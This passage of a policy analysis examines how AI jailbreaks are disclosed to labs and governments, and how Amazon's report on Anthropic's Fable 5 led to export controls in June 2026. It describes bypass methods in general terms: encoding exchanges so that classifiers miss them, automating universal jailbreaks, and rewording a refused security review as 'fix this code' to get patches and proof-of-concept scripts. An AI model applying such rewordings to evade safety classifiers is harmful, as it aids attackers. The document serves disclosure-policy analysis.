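One universal jailbreak encoded the whole exchange so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness because it decided that blocking this one technique wasn't enough. That supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a single report can help a lab against a whole class of jailbreaks, although Anthropic doesn't report how well the new design worked. The government testers had also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its account.

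Anthropic gives no repair times either, but it does describe how it received the findings. It was in touch with the institutes daily during critical phases, and it let their testers see the scores its classifiers gave each attempt. Barton-Cooper's email to xAI the following month got only an automated reply. These were different labs, so the comparison isn't exact, but a government tester with an agreement can evidently reach someone at the lab.

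The special access makes the findings harder to interpret. A tester who can see classifier scores and can't be banned will find jailbreaks that an attacker probably wouldn't, and OpenAI makes this point about UK AISI's results. By the end of the work, UK AISI believed that a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's full set of safeguards required sophisticated techniques, and that developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first. An official who heard only that a government team had found a universal jailbreak could easily overestimate the danger.

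### What the public and other officials learn

CAISI and UK AISI left the labs to publish what the two government bodies had found. UK AISI's statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the two labs' posts. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI is part of, credited CAISI with helping to find the problems and referred readers to the same posts. The labs describe the attacks in general terms and leave out the working prompts, much as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend.

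This is a sensible way to handle dangerous details, but it lets the lab choose which failures to mention and how to describe them. The institutes could have objected to a misleading account, and OpenAI's post includes UK AISI's own assessment. Still, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI disputed any of the dozen or so reports it received, or left any unfixed.

It's also unclear how widely the institutes share findings within government. UK AISI says its work is meant to help labs strengthen their systems and to help governments better understand AI's risks. The second purpose requires it to tell other officials something. Neither lab's account explains who outside the institutes saw the findings, or whether any of those people could use them as grounds for restricting a model.

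### Writing to CISA

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can report it to CISA through its disclosure programme. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* lists three ways the agency learns of flaws: its own analysis, monitoring of public sources, and direct reports. CISA aims to publish at the same time as the maker and the person who reported the flaw, so the lab will probably hear about a jailbreak even if the researcher reports it only to CISA.

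Suppose she has found a phrasing that gets a model to write working code for attacking a power plant's control systems. She has run the code only on her own test equipment, so nobody has been harmed. Would this count?

It shouldn't matter if a jailbreak has caused no harm. CISA has legal authority to receive information about security vulnerabilities, which it defines, quoting the statute, as features of hardware, software, processes or procedures that "could enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". The word "could" means that this includes flaws nobody has exploited. It is less certain whether a model's safeguards are a "security control". Security controls usually keep intruders out of a system, whereas a classifier stops a paying customer from getting certain answers. But both are arguably barriers that someone is trying to get past, and CERT/CC's advisory of April 2025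 shows that at least one established coordinator was willing to treat jailbreaks as flaws whose disclosure is worth coordinating.

The flaw must also relate to critical infrastructure. The power-plant jailbreak arguably meets this requirement, though the connection is in the model's output rather than the model itself. It would be much harder to argue that a jailbreak that produces instructions for growing a pathogen meets it.

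CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, makes this distinction more sharply. This voluntary guide to sharing AI security information with CISA and its partners excludes "AI safety topics", including risks to human life, health, property or the environment, and leaves people to handle those under their own procedures. The pathogen jailbreak is clearly excluded. The power-plant jailbreak is a cybersecurity problem that could also endanger lives, so it could be argued either way. Her report would be more likely to qualify if she described the jailbreak as a way of attacking computer systems and said less about the people who depend on them.

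The EU's Cyber Resilience Act wouldn't help her either. Its reporting deadline starts when a flaw is actively exploited, and her own tests would hardly count as that, even if the model counted as a product under the act.

The channel for reporting to CISA is also changing. CISA has long used VINCE, a web platform for disclosure cases that belongs to Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. CERT/CC announced that CISA would launch its own replacement, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and would accept reports only through it after 17 November. Testers can still use the old portal to reach CERT/CC, so those who want help from both organizations may have to file twice.

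### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before the events that led to export controls on Anthropic's models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes provisions on government access to models before release and a clearinghouse for software flaws.

Section 3 directs several departments to set up the access scheme within 60 days. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". A lab can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the lab can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", meaning organisations that receive it early. The lab and the government can choose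 those partners together.

A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version also added the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, to the officials whom the departments must consult. The order doesn't name CAISI, although CAISI's staff had by then been testing the labs' models for well over a year.

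On this timetable, officials would get a model before a business partner such as Amazon did, and could in principle find its jailbreaks first. But their task under the order is to measure the model's cyber capabilities, and the order doesn't mention testing its safeguards. A very capable model with strong safeguards may pose less immediate danger than a weaker one that anybody can quickly jailbreak.

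The order also provides for confidentiality and "nondisclosure requirements" on the government's access. These protect a lab's trade secrets and could keep a dangerous technique from spreading. But like the bounty NDAs, they could also stop an official from warning a second lab. The order leaves the terms to be set in the scheme.

The order offers no safe harbour to testers outside government. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under laws including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Researchers who test a model's attack code on their own machines aren't the target, but the order contains nothing to reassure those already worried about that act.

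Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that the access scheme was still not public when the White House briefed reporters in mid-July. The administration had already restricted models by other means, through the export controls on Anthropic and a request that OpenAI limit the release of its newest model. Gold reported widespread industry calls for more consistent rules.

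### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the voluntary help of AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury had to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws to avoid duplicate scanning, check that reported flaws are real, and help produce and distribute patches.

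The White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, on 14 July. Officials said it was already receiving reports, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake platform. Engineers from government and industry would decide which flaws to fix first and use AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for more. The administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline in June.

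The White House wouldn't name the companies taking part in Gold Eagle. The Record reported that the initiative was based in the Treasury, but SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration hadn't specified who would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Officials were still building a way to send out details of flaws without leaking them. Civil-society groups had warned in 2023 that the EU's plan to collect unfixed flaws carried much the same risk of leaks.

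In August, CISA and the Treasury released Gold Eagle, a tool for sorting the growing number of reports of flaws found with AI. It receives the reports, checks them and removes duplicates before people at CISA deal with them. Reports that meet CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The experts interviewed in Geller's (2026) *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government had overstated what the tool could do, but saw some value in helping organisations to decide what to patch first.

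Gold Eagle takes in software flaws that people find with the help of AI. A jailbreak is a flaw in the AI model itself, and the order gives the clearinghouse no task concerning such flaws. If the researcher with the power-plant jailbreak used it to find a flaw in a control system, she could report that flaw to Gold Eagle, but the jailbreak would have no obvious place there. CISA tells people with more traditional reports to keep using its normal disclosure platform.

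Companies have also hesitated over what they might risk by reporting. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief who now works in industry, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect those who reported flaws. He thought companies would be especially wary of reporting a flaw that had no fix yet. Most jailbreaks have no fix yet, or only a partial one, so companies would probably be just as reluctant to report them under a similar scheme.

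The main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about cyber threats, and provides for confidentiality. In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether these protections cover their dealings with Gold Eagle, and to look to contracts or government policies for any protection the act doesn't provide. The advice concerns software flaws and doesn't cover jailbreaks.

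Even this protection is temporary, because Congress has extended the act only until 11 December 2026. It had been due to expire at the end of September, and a White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. The House has passed a bill that would keep the act in force through 2035, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate hasn't yet agreed to its version.

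CISA's role in AI security is also unsettled. In October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had helped build Gold Eagle but had no visible part in the White House's next AI security project.

### Who can make a lab act

CAISI and UK AISI, the institutes that know most about jailbreaks, have the least power over labs. They test through voluntary agreements. They can show a lab that its safeguards fail and suggest changes, and a lab that wants to keep their goodwill has reason to listen. But the September 2025 accounts describe no case in which an institute ordered a fix or delayed a release.

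CISA can issue binding directives on cybersecurity, but these apply to civilian federal agencies and generally not to private companies. It can pass a report on to a lab, propose a publication date and warn others. Gold Eagle also coordinates repairs but doesn't order them. The NSA can decide that a model is a covered frontier model, but the lab doesn't have to submit the model for review, and under section 3(c) that part of the order can't be read as authorising a compulsory licence.

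That last provision protects labs less than it appears to. It limits what officials can do under section 3, but section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. One of those powers is export control, which allows the government to restrict who may receive a model, whether or not the lab has agreed to testing.

The order doesn't require officials to ask CAISI to reproduce a jailbreak, or to give the lab time to fix it, before they use that power. A tester who reports a flaw to CISA can expect the agency to follow a procedure that aims to get the flaw fixed and have everyone announce it on the same day. If her report, or a business partner's, goes instead to officials who can restrict a model, the order doesn't require them to follow that procedure.

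## 9 to 12 June 2026: Amazon's report and the suspension of Fable 5

On Thursday 11 June 2026, nine days after Trump signed the order, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable 5, a new model from Amazon's business partner Anthropic. The Commerce Department put export controls on the model the next afternoon, and by about 10 pm Anthropic had switched it off for everyone.

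Nobody disputes that outline, but much of the detail comes from unnamed people close to Amazon, Anthropic or the administration. They disagree about who told whom and when, and all of them had reasons to defend their own side.

### The release and the first calls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it. A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

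Xander Davies of UK AISI publicly reported gaps in Fable's safeguards on the first day, 9 June. He posted on X that his team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions. With two more days of testing, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps using software tools. UK AISI called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

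Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 that week. They got it to identify flaws in existing software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon documented this as a jailbreak that gave users information they could use in a cyberattack, according to Herrera and Nolan's (2026) *The week that changed AI*, published in Fortune. Neither company has publicly given the day or hour of the finding.

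On Thursday Jassy brought up the jailbreak with White House officials during a pre-arranged call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because cyberattacks threaten the financial system. Jassy described the jailbreak to Bessent that day, but also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's leading models. Two people familiar with Amazon described the calls to Herrera and Nolan.

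Amazon shared its report with officials on Thursday night, according to Axios. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

### Friday 12 June

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable, one of them told Axios. At 1 pm Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos because of a "national security threat". The models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 pm.

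Anthropic received a letter imposing the controls at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, written that evening. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed the letter. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, on the fourth day of its release.

NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on reporting by Politico, lists the officials who joined the discussions: Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Commerce Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler and three White House staff members. The list includes nobody from CAISI, although CAISI is part of Lutnick's department.

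### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick used a type of notice that lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export something, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Anthropic had to get a licence before it supplied either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick didn't order Anthropic to switch anything off. He gave no reason for the restrictions, set no end date, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic didn't comply.

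Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign person counts as exporting it to their home country, even if they are in the United States. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". They dispute whether someone who only types questions into a model receives any technology.

If a German student on a visa in Boston and her American flatmate both used Fable, Anthropic needed a licence after 5:21 pm to answer the student, but not the flatmate. Anthropic could see only two accounts in Boston, so blocking whole countries, as it already did with China, wouldn't have separated them. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Checking everyone's papers while protecting their privacy would also have been hard, according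 to AI News' *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026), a copy of a Wired report.

Mythos 5 had far fewer users, and Anthropic knew which organisations they worked for, but it would still have needed to know the nationality of each employee who logged in. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, including Canadians and Britons doing research and development. One export-control expert complained about this in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a Reuters story published by Arab News.

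Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, writes that Anthropic "chose" to remove the models completely. The letter's wording did leave the company that choice, but it had no quick way to keep serving Americans without risking prosecution. Removing the models also met the officials' 1 pm request to take both offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

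The suspension was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan's (2026) *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, also in Fortune. It also affected users outside the United States. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable before it was suspended.

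### Amazon's several roles

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. The investment gives Amazon little formal control. Its Anthropic shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor a board observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, which draws on the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed that autumn.

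Amazon is also Anthropic's supplier and sales agent. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models in Amazon's data centres, and has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. Amazon sells access to Claude through its Bedrock platform and keeps a fee. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the big cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

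Amazon was one of the 12 organisations that received Mythos when Project Glasswing began in April. Its staff had therefore seen what the model could do without Fable's safeguards, and would have had some idea what to look for.

As a competitor, Amazon might gain from Fable's withdrawal, but as an investor it would lose if Anthropic's value fell, and Bedrock would lose sales. Amazon also had reason to show officials that it took security seriously, because its cloud business has government customers. None of the reporting establishes which of these interests, if any, motivated Jassy. His remark to Bessent about every lab's models doesn't suggest a campaign against Anthropic, though the account of that remark comes from people familiar with Amazon. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that the company had "snitched".

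It is also unclear which contract covered the report. Amazon found this jailbreak in the public model, so the Glasswing terms, which Anthropic had relaxed in May, may not have applied.

### Who told Anthropic, and who asked Amazon

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and they mention this before Jassy's call. They give no time and don't say outright that Anthropic heard first. Fable came out on Tuesday and Jassy spoke to officials on Thursday, and the researchers needed part of that time to find the jailbreak and write it up. If Anthropic did hear first, it can't have had much more than two days before officials knew, and may have had only hours. CERT/CC normally gives vendors 45 days before it discloses a vulnerability publicly.

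Anthropic's statements don't establish whether it or the government learned of the report first. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a report that it "believed" was the basis of the directive, so it may have had to work out which report the officials meant. It didn't say when it had received the report, or from whom. In the timeline it published on 30 June, Anthropic named Amazon but said only that the directive came after the government learned of Amazon's report.

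According to Nolan, Politico quoted an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's discussions who said that the government had requested feedback on the new model. Amazon did not confirm this, saying only that it is "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it keeps such discussions private.

The claim seems to conflict with the report that Jassy raised the matter himself during a call about something else. Both could be true if officials had asked Amazon earlier, or if Politico's source meant the point when officials referred Jassy to Bessent. Both versions come from people close to Amazon, and the company looks better if it was answering a question than if it volunteered a complaint about a business partner. Nolan found it unclear whether the White House had prompted the tests themselves. If it had, Amazon was acting more like a government tester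 and would have been expected to report back.

The role of the other companies is even less clear, because Axios doesn't name them or describe what they told officials. They may have found problems themselves, repeated what they had heard about the problems Amazon found, or expressed general unease about selling such a capable model to the public. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. If that is right, the other calls strengthened the complaint without adding a second technique.

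### Whether Anthropic refused a fix

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI and crypto czar who still advised the president, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote on X on 13 June that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

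Sacks said he believed this to be true after talking with people inside and outside government, so at least some of it was second-hand. He was also stepping back from day-to-day AI policy work at the time, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But other officials told Politico much the same story. They were "unmoved" by Amodei's arguments and felt that Amazon's findings gave them "proof", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

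| | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Hours of talks early on Friday (an official, in Axios) | No warning of a national security threat before the 90-minute demand (a source, in Nolan) |
| What officials wanted | A fix or a withdrawal (Sacks, in Tom's Hardware) | Both models offline within 90 minutes (a source, in Axios) |
| Evidence | Amazon's findings were proof enough (officials, in IAPP) | Verbal evidence only, and no specifics in the letter (Anthropic) |
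| Anthropic's reply | Amodei called the jailbreak not serious and refused to fix it (Sacks, in Albergotti) | The technique was simple, and other models could do the same (a source, in Axios) |

The two versions of the first contact may be compatible, since officials could have spent the morning discussing the jailbreak without saying that they considered it a threat to national security. NDTV also relays a claim that officials spent around 24 hours persuading Anthropic. This is hard to fit into the timetable, because Amazon sent its report on Thursday night and the letter arrived before 5:30 pm on Friday. The 24 hours probably include the officials' discussions among themselves.

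Sacks is probably right that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The models were still running when the letter came, and Anthropic's statement doesn't deny that officials had asked. The evidence that Anthropic refused to make a fix is weaker. Nobody could have retrained and tested a classifier in 90 minutes, and Anthropic didn't announce one that blocks Amazon's technique until 30 June. If officials offered a choice between a fix and a withdrawal within 90 minutes, only withdrawal was feasible. Anthropic could have offered to suspend Fable for a few days while it worked on a fix, but no account mentions such an offer. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the controls.

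Anthropic's complaint that it knew too little is also only partly justified. By that evening it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and argued with officials about how serious it was. If Amazon had notified it promptly, Anthropic may have had the technical findings before the government called. It would still have lacked the government's reasons for treating the findings as an emergency. Those reasons matter for deciding whether to recall a product but are less necessary for repairing it.

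### The quarrels before June

Relations between Anthropic and the administration had been bad for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Anthropic then got into a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) recounts from the prospectus. No US business had previously received that label, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

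The release of Mythos in April seemed to improve relations between Anthropic and the administration, because Anthropic consulted security agencies about who should get it. But the two then fell out over the list of recipients. The administration approved 111, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to supply the new names, during which the administration began to consider export controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, which relays a Washington Post report.

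One of the new recipients was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. US officials alleged it had ties to China, which SK Telecom denies. Anthropic cut off its access at the government's request, days before the export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. A source close to Anthropic said the company had acted quickly.

The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to the Washington Post report, which Herrera and Nolan also cite. Albergotti adds another possible cause, a suspicion in the White House that a China-linked group had got into Mythos. His source couldn't explain how officials knew, and Anthropic says officials never raised it when they discussed the jailbreak with the company.

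This evidence suggests that Amazon's report did not cause the suspension by itself. A person close to the administration told Wired that a "confluence of events" had convinced the White House it couldn't trust Anthropic to protect its best technology. The order's scope also suggests other causes. It covered Mythos 5, whose users had no need to get round Fable's safeguards because their model already had fewer. It also sorted users by nationality, although a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. Both features make more sense as a response to the quarrel over who received Mythos. However, the government may have used export law because it was the quickest power available, and that law would have sorted users by nationality whatever the reason for using it.

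The Pentagon dispute is a weaker explanation. Sacks denied any connection, as one would expect, but Reuters also reported that the dispute had shown signs of easing in parts of the government. The dispute probably still made officials less willing to believe Amodei when he told them the jailbreak was minor.

The timing of the controls is difficult to explain without Amazon's involvement. Officials had known the release date, and Fable ran for two days without any public objection from them. UK AISI's post on Tuesday described a jailbreak that sounds at least as worrying, but no controls followed until about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Most likely, some officials already wanted controls, and Amazon's report gave them an opportunity to act, along with support from a respected company. Nobody outside the administration can tell whether the National Security Agency would have prevailed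 a week or a month later anyway.

### The four days against the usual steps

The method CERT/CC uses for software flaws gives a rough standard for judging what happened up to the shutdown.

| Step | What happened by the night of 12 June | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to the maker | Amazon notified Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan | Met, if they are right |
| Maker hears first | No account gives the time of Amazon's notice | Unknown |
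| Maker confirms the flaw | Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and disputed its importance | Met |
| Independent check | No account describes government testers reproducing the result | Unknown |
| Finder keeps the details from the public | Amazon published nothing | Met |
| Agreed time for a fix | Officials set a 90-minute deadline, and no fix was ready | Missed |
| Warning to other affected labs | Jassy told Bessent of his concern about other labs' models, but nobody reports that he told the labs | Unknown |
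| Joint advisory | Anthropic published its own account, Lutnick gave no reasons, and Amazon declined to discuss the matter | Missed |

Most of what went wrong happened after Amazon made its report. The software industry's disclosure customs didn't stop Amazon from going to a government. But Bessent's office could do little to help fix the flaw, and the administration used the information to restrict the product before a fix existed.

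Amazon could have asked for conditions before it handed over the report, such as a week for Anthropic to respond or a check by CAISI, but no account mentions any. Herrera and Nolan couldn't establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow, though they considered it almost certain that he knew how tense relations were between Anthropic and the people he was talking to.

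## 13 to 30 June 2026: what the report showed and how the controls were lifted

Amazon didn't publish its report, so outsiders rely on descriptions by people who read it or spoke to someone who had. The two fullest descriptions come from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. Both wanted the government to lift the controls, and officials gave reporters little technical detail to compare with the two accounts.

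### "Fix this code"

Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of flaws. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosure and sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department. Anthropic sent Amazon's paper to her privately. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

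By her account, the researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Anthropic's Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable refused. When they asked the models to "fix this code" instead, Fable wrote patches. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the patches.

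The code that Anthropic describes as demonstrating how to exploit a flaw is probably one of these scripts. A script that checks whether a patch works usually tries to trigger the flaw, so it will also trigger the flaw in any unpatched copy of the program. Security teams call such code a proof of concept. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said these centred on Fable's ability to write it.

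Fable refused to look for security flaws but found them when the researchers reworded the request. Moussouris notes that defenders make such requests every day, but goes too far in concluding that the researchers therefore hadn't bypassed anything. As Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weak spots in someone else's program.

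Anthropic accepts that the technique got past a safeguard but calls it a borderline case. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique only got through requests that fell within this margin.

### What weaker models could do

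Anthropic tested whether other models could produce the outputs in Amazon's report. Models including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the report's single exploit demonstration: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the outputs added very little to what an attacker could already do.

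The results come only from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in them. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, or whether it gave the weaker models any hints. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, also said Amazon's findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models. He had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, but he didn't report an experiment of his own.

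Even a perfect replication would leave open the more important question of what Fable might do that Haiku 4.5 can't, because tasks that Haiku can do don't test for this. Known and planted flaws are useful in a first test because the researchers can check the answers, but they may be easy to find, and the known ones may even appear in a model's training data.

Suppose an attacker has banking software with an undiscovered flaw that Mythos 5 would catch but Opus 4.8 would miss. If the attacker gives the code to Fable and asks for a fix, the technique might bring out the full ability of the underlying model, or another safeguard might prevent this. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes only the test results. To find out which would happen, somebody would have to try the technique on flaws that the weaker models miss,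 and no published account describes such a trial.

In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos gave two reasons to expect limited harm. He said nobody could give Fable the entire core of the Linux operating system and get back all its security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. He also said only the Mythos models, which Anthropic reserved for vetted users, could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous chains of attack. According to Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government’s Nerves*, The Wall Street Journal reported that independent researchers had found no full jailbreak in Amazon's report and no use of Fable to write the code needed for a cyberattack. This makes a disaster less likely, though a skilled attacker could still do some of the chaining by hand.

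### The open letter

Stamos organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross. It had more than 40 signatures by the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 within days. Moussouris signed it, as did Sven Cattell, who had proposed coordinated disclosure for AI two years earlier.

The letter's signatories asked the government to lift the controls. They also set out conditions for any future regulation of models: scientific evaluation, democratic rule-making, enough time for a lab to fix a problem, and no more restriction than public safety requires. They described the research as a test of whether a section of code was insecure, a judgment any model must be able to make to write secure code.

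Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed the letter without reading Amazon's paper. Their signatures therefore show how much the profession wanted the model back, but they aren't 150 independent checks of the evidence. Still, the letter's case for defenders doesn't depend on the paper. Companies have decades of old code to repair, and the signatories expected Chinese models to catch up within months. Taking the best American model away from the people doing the repairs does harm even if the jailbreak was real.

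Moussouris had seen export controls hurt defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and sensitive technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She then spent years in the US expert group that negotiated exemptions for defensive work.

The letter's weakest claim is that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 does this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

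### The officials' case

Officials' fears had some support inside Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher there with a reputation as a sceptic, had advised colleagues in March not to release Mythos yet. He called it the first model that could "find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale". By June Mythos had found more than 10,000 bugs, according to the Journal's story.

An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. Models at that level or above would have to go through the administration so it could make sure the government's own defences were ready. This partly answers the complaint that GPT-5.5 could do the same things and stayed on sale. Only safeguards kept Fable's users from Mythos's abilities, so a gap in those safeguards could matter more than the modest material Amazon got through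 it. Sacks made a similar argument, writing that it was hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it enabled the operation of a cyberweapon, though Amazon's tests hadn't shown that this one did.

The officials also had to decide before anyone could know how much the technique could do. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable within days, so could foreign adversaries. The Journal reported that they grew more alarmed on Friday 12 June as they talked to the government's security experts. Anthropic can switch a model back on, but nobody can undo an attack on a bank or a power grid. That is a good argument for a short pause while CAISI tests the technique on harder targets. It is a weaker argument for restrictions with no end date and no stated conditions for lifting them.

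The argument from uncertainty also needs a limit, because testers can jailbreak every leading model with enough effort. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first insisted on guardrails for Fable that nobody could bypass. No lab knows how to build such guardrails. If officials had held to that demand, they could have justified keeping any model this strong off the market permanently.

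Officials also complained about Anthropic's manner. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated. A senior official blamed its "recklessness" in responding, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Some officials were frustrated that they couldn't immediately reach Amodei by phone, although a source close to Anthropic said he was on a call within an hour.

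This complaint has some merit. Anthropic could fairly argue that the outputs were minor, but on 12 June it couldn't have known that every variant of the technique was harmless too. It had also described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, so it might have expected officials to worry.

Some of the complaint was political, however. Officials called Moussouris a "radical Democrat", and a source objected that Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity chief whom Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis. Kahn reports a suggestion that her involvement inflamed the dispute. Her politics have no bearing on what Fable does when someone asks it to fix code. A better objection was that Anthropic had picked its own reviewer and no other outsider could check her analysis.

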